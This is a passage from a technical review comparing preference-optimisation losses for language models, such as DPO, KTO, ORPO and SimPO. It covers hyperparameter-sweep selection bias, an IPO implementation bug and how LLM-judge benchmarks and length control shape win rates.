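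Of the three method papers, the SimPO paper has the strongest DPO baseline. Meng and colleagues trained DPO on the same pairs as SimPO and searched over its learning rate and $\beta$. SimPO still has an extra parameter to search over, the offset $\gamma$, and the extra search can itself raise SimPO's score. In the *RainbowPO* experiments, SimPO kept almost half of its lead over DPO after longer training and further tuning of both methods. This is better evidence for a loss function than anything in the KTO or ORPO papers.

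### The same methods with and without SFT

Researchers who propose a new method have a reason to look for settings that suit it. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) proposed no method of their own in *Insights into Alignment*. They trained Mistral 7B on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with DPO, IPO, KTO and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO). CPO drops DPO's reference policy and adds an SFT term, which makes it the closest of the four to ORPO.

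Each method was applied separately to three models: one with SFT on UltraChat, the base model without SFT, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects). The SFT column gives the score of a model trained on UltraChat without preference learning.

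| Starting model | Test | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | GSM8K | 26.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.7 | 27.9 |
| After SFT | TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| After SFT | MMLU | 60.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 59.1 |
| Base model | GSM8K | 26.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 | 42.2 | 34.2 |
| Base model | TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Base model | MMLU | 60.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
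| Instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 37.7 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA | 49.5 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | MMLU | 61.0 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 61.7 | 60.5 |

The first row is close to a replication of KTO's maths result. The model family, preference data, $\beta$ and number of epochs are the same, and the learning rate is again DPO's default. KTO again scores higher, but by 4.1 points instead of 13.5. The optimiser, batch size and number of worked examples in the test prompt differed, and the two SFT checkpoints may have too. Details that neither paper treats as important may therefore account for much of the original gap.

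Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods in all three scenarios. Their results don't support this for the instruction-tuned model, where CPO scores highest on GSM8K and DPO on TruthfulQA. They also name KTO the winner on MT-Bench, but in their table IPO scores 7.60, while KTO and DPO both score 7.51.

Another table misreports DPO's average over seven reasoning tests after SFT as 65.64, which is below the SFT model's 66.09. The seven scores in that row average 68.29. The 65.64 is DPO's average on two question-answering tests and was probably copied from there. With the correct average, KTO's lead over DPO in reasoning shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.5.

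Skipping SFT had opposite effects on different kinds of test. All four methods scored higher on MMLU and TruthfulQA when they started from the base model, and all except IPO scored higher on GSM8K. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, DPO and IPO without SFT did worse than the SFT model, while KTO and CPO came close to it. The KTO result fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that KTO can work without SFT. But Saeidi and colleagues give no scores for the base model itself, so the higher academic scores could mean that preference training improved the base model, or only that SFT on UltraChat had made it worse at these tests.

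All the runs used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. That $\beta$ is the recommended default for KTO, but it is 20 times DPO's best value and 100 times IPO's in the sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which used the same base model and preference data. The shared $\beta$ therefore suited KTO far better than the other methods, although the learning rate was a tenth of what KTO's inventors recommend. The runs may also have used too much data for all four methods, which did best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. A ranking after 63,000 pairs therefore partly reflects how well each method tolerates too much training.

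### Factuality, safety and diversity

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, scored several qualities separately because a single win rate can hide differences that matter when choosing a method. They took a LLaMA 7B model with SFT on general instructions and trained it with DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO on 10,800 safety examples and about 9,700 general ones.

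Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer in factuality, conciseness and other respects. On a sample of 1,920 answers, its judgments matched those of human experts 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request). The researchers measured diversity by generating 16 answers to each prompt and averaging three measures of how much they differed.

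The table shows results on prompts from outside the training data, at a sampling temperature of 1.0. The factuality, conciseness and diversity scores use AlpacaEval prompts. The proactivity score uses harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, and the safety score combines results on these requests with a check for needless refusals on AlpacaEval. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety | Diversity |
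|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 60.2 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 91.7 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 71.2 | 55.9 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 86.2 | 53.6 |

Each of the four preference methods comes first in at least one column. KTO leads on factuality, but it is only 0.7 points ahead of DPO, and with 805 prompts the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points. The gaps in safety and conciseness are much larger. DPO's long answers raise its proactivity score and lower its conciseness score.

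Some of the rankings also change with the prompts or the sampling temperature. The wide gap in conciseness on AlpacaEval disappears on summaries of Reddit posts, where the four methods score between 52.9 and 53.7. On AlpacaEval, ORPO scores slightly higher than DPO for factuality at a temperature of 0.1 (64.2 to 63.4) but lower at 1.0. PPO's low-temperature results are unreliable because two tables in the paper contradict each other. One gives its conciseness on familiar prompts as 64%, while the other implies 31%.

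The clearest differences were in generalisation. Janiak and colleagues measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused, using new prompts from the training dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and from two other datasets. The table gives these rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
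| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |

On familiar prompts, all four methods look fairly safe. On DataAdvisor, DPO and PPO still refuse nearly everything, but KTO answers a third of the harmful requests and ORPO almost half. A test on PKU-SafeRLHF alone would not have shown this difference. DPO's success here is consistent with the experiment in which it made models refuse less often, because most pairs in that experiment contained two refusals, whereas Janiak and colleagues selected examples with one safe and one unsafe answer.

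The loss may not be the main reason for these gaps, because the settings differed and only PPO's KL penalty was tuned. KTO ran with $\beta=0.5$, a value its inventors suggest for reference models that are already very good, and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of their recommendation. DPO ran with $\beta=0.1$ and twice its default learning rate. These choices would keep KTO closer to the unsafe SFT model and let DPO move further away. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT term explains ORPO's result. This is plausible because the term mostly repeats what the model has already learned, and dropping it after an SFT stage greatly improved ORPO in the controlled experiments.

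The two papers that measured diversity report opposite results for ORPO. Janiak and colleagues found that ORPO's answers to the same prompt varied more than DPO's. Hong and colleagues found that they varied less on Phi-2, with an average similarity of 0.89 for ORPO and 0.80 for DPO. Both teams used the cosine similarity of text embeddings, but Janiak and colleagues also used two other measures. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether ORPO reduces or preserves diversity.

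### An error in the IPO code

In January 2024, researchers at Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two 7B models in a blog post, *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods*. They trained the models with each method at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.9 and scored the results on MT-Bench. IPO did poorly at first. After talking to IPO's inventors, the researchers found that the TRL library summed the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens when it should have averaged them. With the corrected code, IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired data.

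The size of the effect follows from the IPO loss. Suppose both answers in a pair have $L$ tokens, and write $m$ for the summed margin. Averaging gives

$$\left(\frac{m}{L}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2=\frac{1}{L^2}\left(m-\frac{L}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

For answers of equal length $L$, the averaged loss at a given $\beta$ equals the summed loss at $\beta/L$, apart from a constant factor that Adam largely cancels. With $\beta=0.1$ and 300-token answers, the target for the summed margin is 5 in the faulty version and 1,500 in the corrected one. The model reaches a margin of 5 when each token's probability changes by less than 1%. Beyond that margin, the faulty loss pushes the model back towards the reference policy.

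The faulty code therefore tested something close to IPO with a $\beta$ hundreds of times too large. A wide sweep of $\beta$ didn't reveal the problem, because even the smallest value tried, 0.01, was ten times the best one that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found for IPO on UltraFeedback. IPO results from this period are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced them.

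### What model developers chose

Model developers have less reason to promote a particular loss, but also less reason to isolate its effect. For Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI compared DPO, length-normalised DPO, SimPO and PPO on an early checkpoint, and chose length-normalised DPO because it had the best average score. This compares the losses directly, but only on particular data and with a limited hyperparameter search for each method.

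For SmolLM3 (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face chose Anchored Preference Optimization, the family that includes APO-Zero. Its developers described the objective as more stable than DPO's and reported better results in internal tests. In the controlled chat experiments at 8B, APO-Zero scored almost four points lower than DPO. These findings are compatible because the models, data and benchmarks all differ. Others can't infer from either developer's choice which loss will work best for them. Preference training also weakened SmolLM3 on long documents. The developers fixed this by merging its weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, so the released model's scores reflect the merge as well as the loss.

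The developers of SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 (2025), the Allen Institute's later model, put much of their design effort into the preference pairs. They took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so that the two differed clearly in quality. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 3 on these pairs with DPO and found that further SFT on the chosen answers alone made the model worse. The gain came from the contrast with the weak answers, which every pairwise loss in this comparison can use.

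## Statistics of tuning: how hyperparameter sweeps change the ranking

Papers usually report a method's best score from a sweep, in which researchers train the method at many settings. That score tends to rise with the number of runs, even if none of the extra settings is any better. When one method leads another by a point or two, part of the lead may therefore come from differences between their sweeps.

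### What a best-of-sweep score estimates

A setting's true quality is its average score over many training runs and fresh sets of prompts, and any one measured score is that average plus noise. If researchers fix a setting in advance and train once, the score is noisy but unbiased. The winner of a sweep, however, probably won partly through luck, so its score tends to overstate its quality. This bias arises whenever researchers choose a setting on the same benchmark whose score they report.

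Suppose that all settings are equally good and that each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. That is about the error that Gorbatovski and colleagues give for length-controlled win rates at 8B. The best score then exceeds the truth by these amounts on average:

| Number of runs | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
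| 6 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 1.6 |

A method with 24 runs would beat an equally good method with six runs by about half a point, and an equally good method with a single default run by 1.6 points. The default run is unbiased unless someone chose the default because it did well on the same benchmark.

Real settings differ in quality, which reduces the bias because a setting that is several points worse is very unlikely to win by luck. With two settings, the winner's score is on average 0.45 points too high if they are equally good and 0.31 points too high if one is truly a point better.

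Shared prompts also reduce the bias, because all the models in a sweep answer the same 805 AlpacaEval questions. If those questions suit the base model, every score rises and the choice of winner stays the same. Only noise that differs between runs can make a model win by luck. If prompt noise has a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the part that differs has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, and the excess for 24 runs drops from 1.6 points to 1.1. The 1.6-point figure is therefore an upper estimate for prompt noise.

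Noise from the training seed doesn't cancel in this way because it is independent between runs. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples. If seed noise also had a standard deviation of 0.8, the excess for 24 runs would be 1.9 points, even with the correlation of 0.5 between prompt scores.

A gain from lucky prompts disappears when the model is tested on new ones. A gain from a lucky seed stays in the trained weights, so the model really is better, but someone who retrains at the same setting with a new seed can't expect the same gain. A company releasing one model can reasonably keep a lucky run, but researchers comparing losses should choose settings on one set of prompts, retrain with new seeds and test on another set of prompts.

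Gorbatovski and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose settings and to report results, so their reported 8B win rates are the highest in each method's grid. Arena-Hard provides a partial check because it tests the same models on different prompts. SimPO leads there with 21.5%, followed by ORPO with 20.9%, IPO with 19.1% and DPO with 19.0%. ORPO narrowly led on AlpacaEval 2, but the intervals are almost two points either way, so the order of these four is uncertain on both benchmarks. The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods appears on both, with the pointwise methods scoring between 13.5% and 17.3% on Arena-Hard.

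### The three best settings of each method

Gorbatovski and colleagues also report the average of each method's three best settings, which the table gives for the 8B chat models. For each method, the number of runs is the number of $\beta$ values they list times the number of learning rates.

| Method | Runs | Best win rate | Average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| IPO | 18 | 28.18 | 27.07 |
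| SimPO | 7 | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| ORPO | 24 | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| NCA | 36 | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| ASFT | 24 | 20.82 | 20.26 |

ORPO has the highest single score of the four pairwise methods but the lowest top-three average. Its second- and third-best settings average 24.4, almost four points below its best. If all 24 settings were equally good and the noise between runs were 0.8 points, the best would lead the average of the next two by about half a point. Either ORPO's settings differ in quality, or the noise is larger than 0.8 points. The best run used $\beta=0.5$, and the original $\beta=1$ scored 3.46 points lower, so ORPO may have a narrow optimum. A few more runs at $\beta=0.5$ with new seeds would show which explanation is right.

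The best score is more relevant to someone who can run a fine search, while the top-three average is more relevant to someone who will try two or three settings on a new dataset. IPO and SimPO lead on the top-three average, and DPO is ahead of ORPO.

The top-three average is also biased by selection. Under the same assumptions as before, it exceeds the true value by 1.3 points with 24 runs and by 0.7 with seven. It also depends on the spacing of the grid, since the top three runs will be nearly identical if the settings near the optimum are close together. The standard deviations that Gorbatovski and colleagues report beside these averages measure variation across the three settings, not across seeds.

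Every pairwise top-three average is higher than every pointwise one, which Gorbatovski and colleagues take as evidence that the gap is not due to a single lucky setting. The run counts strengthen their case, because the pointwise methods had more chances of a high score by luck (24 to 36 runs each, against 7 to 24 for the pairwise methods) and still scored lower.

At 3B the scores are so close that the ranking depends on whether methods are compared by best score or by top-three average. NCA ranks last of the eight methods by best score (10.33) but fourth by top-three average (10.23), while ASFT drops from fourth to seventh.

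### What equal tuning could mean

The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of runs. This puts methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage, because trying six values of each takes six runs for one hyperparameter and 36 for two. Another rule is to give every method the same amount of compute. In Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, a training run takes 6.17 hours with SimPO and almost 8 with DPO, so the time for 24 DPO runs would cover 31 SimPO runs. The seven extra runs would raise SimPO's best score by less than 0.1 points through luck, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters for these two methods.

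The range of values matters more. Since $\beta$ values aren't comparable between losses, testing the same list for each loss doesn't treat them equally. A fairer grid covers the same range of behaviour for every loss, from runs that barely leave the reference policy to runs that drift too far from it. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie outside it.

By this test, the 8B sweep has some gaps. DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest, so wider ranges might have raised five of the eight scores. SimPO had a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the ratio from Meng and colleagues and justified the single learning rate by noting that the datasets and model size matched. SimPO's score therefore reflects more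 tuning than its seven runs, but the earlier runs by other people did not give it extra chances at a lucky score in this sweep.

Search ranges are often far less even than this. Liao and colleagues introduce RMiPO, a variant of SimPO that adjusts the offset $\gamma$ for each pair, and list what they searched for each baseline. These are five of the methods:

| Method | Values | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
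| DPO | $\beta$: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 3 |
| KTO | $\beta$: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, with both $\lambda$ weights fixed at 1 | 3 |
| IPO | $\tau$: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 4 |
| SimPO | Four values of $\beta$ from 2 to 8, six of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 1.6 | 24 |
| RMiPO | $\beta=2$, $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6 | 1 |

With noise of 0.8 points, the best of 24 runs would score on average 0.9 points higher than the best of three by luck alone. SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the four settings that Liao and colleagues report, so luck could explain only a small part of the gap.

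The range of $\beta$ values searched for DPO is a more likely explanation. In the sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO did best at $\beta=0.003$ on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, below all three values in the table. In Liao and colleagues' own sensitivity test on Mistral 7B, DPO did best at 0.01, the lowest value they tried, and several other values gave models that scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench. On the 8B Llama base models, SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 points in Liao and colleagues' results and by 0.8 in those of Gorbatovski and colleagues. The two teams used different versions of Llama 3, so the wider DPO search may not explain the whole difference.

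IPO also changes rank, trailing SimPO by 7.6 points in one set of results and leading it by 0.5 in the other. This change is harder to attribute to the search range, because the meaning of $\tau$ depends on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities.

$\beta$ rescales the gradient and also changes which pairs get the most weight. Liao and colleagues are therefore wrong that it only rescales the gradient, which is their reason for tuning mostly $\gamma$. Their own DPO results, which depend heavily on $\beta$, also count against their argument.

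Liao and colleagues describe RMiPO as free of manual tuning. However, its two limits on $\gamma$, 0.3 and 1.6, are the ends of the range they searched for SimPO, so RMiPO benefits from what others learned by tuning SimPO. If they fixed these limits before looking at the benchmarks, RMiPO's scores are not inflated by picking the best result from a sweep. Its 4.4-point lead over SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct would then, if anything, understate the real difference.

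### Choosing settings without the benchmark

One way to avoid the bias is to choose settings by some other measure. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) used reward accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs for which a method's own score ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. This takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write any answers and no judge is needed.

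Reward accuracy favoured $\beta=0.01$, the smallest value tested, for every model, but a model can rank given answers well and still write bad ones. For DPO on Llama 3.2 1B with $\beta=0.01$, the win rate against the model's own SFT starting point fell from 44.7% to 11.8% over five epochs. With $\beta=0.05$, it reached 51.4% late in training.

The order in which Najafi and Fyshe tuned the hyperparameters may have contributed. They chose a learning rate with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, then varied $\beta$. A learning rate that suits $\beta=0.1$ can let the policy drift too far at $\beta=0.01$. A joint search over both would have avoided this but required more runs.

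Liao and colleagues saw a related problem. Their training curves and in-domain validation results looked similar across settings, but MT-Bench scores varied sharply. At least in these two studies, validation on preference pairs seems too insensitive for choosing between settings. Using a judge model to score responses to a separate set of prompts would be closer to what the final benchmark measures.

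Najafi and Fyshe went on to train every method at three values of $\beta$ and report the best results over all values and epochs. Their own method, MMPO, raises the combined probability of both answers with more weight on the chosen one, and adds a DPO-like term. They present the comparison with DPO in two ways. One picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on ten general language tests, and the other picks the checkpoint with the highest win rate. These are the win rates against each SFT model, averaged over two judges:

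| Model | MMPO, by accuracy | DPO, by accuracy | MMPO, by win rate | DPO, by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 61.9 | 6.2 | 68.1 | 16.3 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 66.5 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.0 | 46.6 | 67.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

At 360M parameters, the winner depends on the rule for selecting checkpoints from the same training runs. Selecting by general accuracy puts MMPO ahead by nine points, while selecting by win rate puts DPO ahead by four. At 8B, DPO's lead shrinks from seven points to one.

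Najafi and Fyshe also report that they couldn't reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO, and that DPO won in all their experiments. This result is weak evidence against SimPO. Their search for SimPO covered $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend at least 2.0. Najafi and Fyshe's formula for SimPO also lacks the division by length. Their $\beta$ values were too small if their code averages over tokens anyway, and they tested a different loss if it follows the printed formula.

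### A study of 160,000 training runs

The sweeps in preference learning are small compared with one from a neighbouring field where, as in offline preference learning, policies learn from a fixed dataset. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies to control simulated robots, navigate mazes or play Atari games. They used ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with about 200 runs per dataset for most algorithms.

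On 49 of the datasets, Omi and colleagues compared their tuned models with reference runs that used the original code and the recommended or closest available settings. Two of the algorithms reversed order. In the reference runs, BCQ, which keeps a policy's actions close to those in the data, beat IQL, which learns the value of actions without evaluating any outside the data. After tuning, IQL beat BCQ on both of the study's summary measures. The tuned models also used different code, so tuning may not be the only cause of the reversal.

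Finding a good model and ranking the algorithms took different amounts of search. On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 runs, but the ranking took more runs to settle. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 runs, but the best scores kept rising after that.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Even a small sweep can therefore separate good settings from bad ones, but the highest score among the good ones may be due as much to the seed as to the setting.

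For this reason they rank each algorithm by its average over the best quarter of its settings. To check this measure, they retrained each algorithm with five seeds at a single setting near the top of its sweep. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.94 on one summary measure and 0.83 on the other, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

The choice of benchmarks changed the ranking too. When Omi and colleagues drew 10 to 15 datasets at random, the winner differed from the overall winner in 21% to 25% of draws. With 25 datasets, it differed in about 10%. Papers on preference methods often rely on two or three chat benchmarks. Each covers many kinds of question, but researchers who choose benchmarks after seeing the results could still favour one method.

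The specific numbers probably don't carry over to language models. A control policy usually starts from random weights and can fail completely, while preference training makes a short adjustment to a model that already works, so settings and seeds may matter less. But a judge model adds noise to the scores, while a simulator gives exact rewards. The general warning still applies, because it follows from taking the maximum of noisy scores.

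Measuring seed noise directly in preference training is practical. At one to two GPU-days per run, as in the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, five runs at one setting would take five to ten GPU-days and estimate the standard deviation to within about a third. Detecting a true difference of one point between two methods takes more runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, each method needs about ten runs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

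### Scores as a function of search budget

Instead of one best score, researchers can report how good the best result is likely to be after one run, two runs, and so on. They don't have to repeat the sweep to do this. Suppose a random search has produced $N$ scores, sorted from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(N)}$. If someone had made only $k$ of these runs, chosen at random, the expected best score would be

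$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }k]=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\,v_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the $i$-th score is the highest of the $k$. Suppose four runs of method A score 26, 26, 25 and 25, and four runs of method B score 28, 24, 23 and 21.

| Runs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 28.0 |

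A paper that reports only the best scores would show B ahead by two points, but A is the better choice for someone who can do only one run. The same curves also make sweeps of different sizes comparable, since readers can compare both methods at the same number of runs.

The curve has the same selection bias as the scores used to compute it. Ranking the runs on one set of prompts and using their scores on another set in the formula removes the part of the bias due to prompts. The curve also depends on the search range, so a badly placed grid makes a method look worse at every budget. The formula assumes that the runs are interchangeable, so it doesn't suit a staged search like that of Najafi and Fyshe, in which later runs depend on the results of earlier ones.

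The main difficulty is the number of runs. At one to two GPU-days each, 25 runs for each of eight methods would take 200 to 400 GPU-days for a single model and dataset, between a third and two thirds of what Gorbatovski and colleagues used for their whole project. Every run also needs judging, on two sets of prompts if one set is used for selection. But researchers who have already run a sweep can draw the curve with almost no extra work, and a group with enough compute for only six runs per method can still publish the curve up to six runs.

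## Studies of the judges: what a win rate measures

Most of the chat scores in the earlier comparisons come from a judge model. Even if every method gets the same data and a fair hyperparameter sweep, one can still score higher because the judge rates its writing style more highly.

### How three benchmarks turn answers into a score

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chat model. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer them. GPT-4 Turbo then compares the two answers, presented in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

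In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask questions and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They used GPT-4 Turbo to count how many of seven qualities each question had, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They dropped questions with fewer than six and took two from each of 250 topics, which left 500. The baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer first and then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale. It does this twice per question, once with the answers in each order, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

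*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline answer, and a model's score is its average grade.

### Comparing two methods prompt by prompt

The 1.5-point sampling error mentioned earlier for a win rate near 25% is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/805}$. The sampling error of the difference between two such models is 2.2 points if their errors are independent, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

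The errors are rarely independent, though, because both models answer the same prompts. Suppose one model wins on 201 prompts and the other on 225. On 173 prompts both win, on 28 only the first does, and on 52 only the second does. The prompts on which they have the same result cancel out, and the standard error of the lead is

$$\frac{\sqrt{28+52-24^2/805}}{805}\approx 1.1\text{ points}$$

The same 3-point lead is now 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.4. Models trained from one checkpoint on the same pairs probably get the same result on many prompts, so some leads in the earlier tables may be better supported than they look. Readers would need the verdict on every prompt to check this, but Gorbatovski and colleagues report separate errors for each method.

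MT-Bench is much less precise. If grades vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 80 questions has a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the 0.09 by which IPO led KTO and DPO in the comparison by Saeidi and colleagues. Li and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for 20 well-known chat models and found that the intervals didn't overlap for 22.6% of model pairs on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. Those models came from different developers and differed widely in strength, so all three benchmarks would distinguish fewer pairs of models that differ only in their preference loss.

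A shared baseline also hides some differences between methods. Suppose method A beats the baseline on 30 prompts out of 100, and method B beats it on 25 of those 30. Both lose on the other 70 prompts, but B's answers there are better than A's. A has the higher win rate, yet B would win at least 70 of 100 direct comparisons. Graded verdicts would reveal part of B's advantage, but only if the judge gives an answer that narrowly loses a noticeably higher probability of beating the baseline than one that clearly loses.

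This can happen even if the judge's preferences are consistent. But Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, point out that preferences between texts need not be transitive (a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), so the choice of baseline is a possible confounder. When they varied the design of Arena-Hard, the baseline and the instructions to the judge had the largest effects on the scores. Replacing the carefully filtered questions with ones from non-technical internet forums hardly changed the ranking.

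### Random and systematic judge error

Sampling error comes from the choice of prompts. The judge can also be wrong about an answer, and the consequences depend on whether its mistakes are related to the method. Let $w$ be the share of prompts on which a model's answer is truly better than the baseline's. If the judge recognises a share $a$ of these wins and wrongly awards a win on a share $b$ of the losses, the measured win rate is

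$$a\,w+b\,(1-w)$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time on both wins and losses, for every method, has $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, so the measured win rate is $0.2+0.6w$, where $w$ is the true win rate. Two methods with true win rates of 25% and 30% then score 35% and 38%. The order is preserved, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes about three times as many prompts as with a perfect judge.

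Suppose that both methods have a true win rate of 25%, but one writes in a style the judge is biased toward. The judge wrongly counts 24% of that method's losses as wins, compared with 20% of the other's. The scores are again 38% and 35%, although neither method is better, and testing more prompts would only make the false lead look more certain.

Human labels can distinguish the two cases. People judge the same answers on a subset of the prompts, and researchers correct the judge's score by adding the average difference between the human verdicts and the judge's. Small gaps require many labels. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of prompts and its errors on the two methods are unrelated, a subset of 200 prompts leaves the corrected gap with a standard error of at least 4.5 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 4,000 prompts, five times as many as AlpacaEval has, with human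 verdicts on both methods' answers.

### How length control works

The judges' best-known systematic error is a preference for long answers. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one.

They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

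$$q=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ measures the general strength of model $m$ relative to baseline $b$. In the second term, $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so lengthening an already very long answer has little effect. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on model $m$. The last term accounts for prompts that are hard for the baseline, with a difficulty $\gamma_x$ estimated from all models on the leaderboard.

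To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts. If the length term for a long answer is 0.4 and the other terms add up to −1 on some prompt, the predicted chance of winning is 35%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to 27%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varies only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise, standard and detailed instructions. On the public leaderboard, the correction also cut a DPO-trained Mistral model's lead over a KTO-trained one from 1.7 points (34.9% against 33.2%) to 0.3 (30.0% against 29.7%). The DPO model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and the KTO model's 2,521, against 2,049 for the baseline. The DPO entry also used the best of 16 sampled answers, so even its lead before length control is weak evidence about the loss.

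Length control doesn't remove the whole effect of verbosity. Claude 2.1's score still rose from 18.2% with the concise instruction to 30.3% with the detailed one, with no change in training. Some of that rise may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be more useful. The regression can't separate useful detail from padding, so it may also remove part of a real improvement. Its length coefficient is weakly regularised to prevent scores from being inflated by cutting short the answers that are likely to lose. This trick raised GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9% under an unregularised correction and to 12.2% under the regularised one. The regression doesn't include other features that a judge may favour, such as lists or a confident tone.

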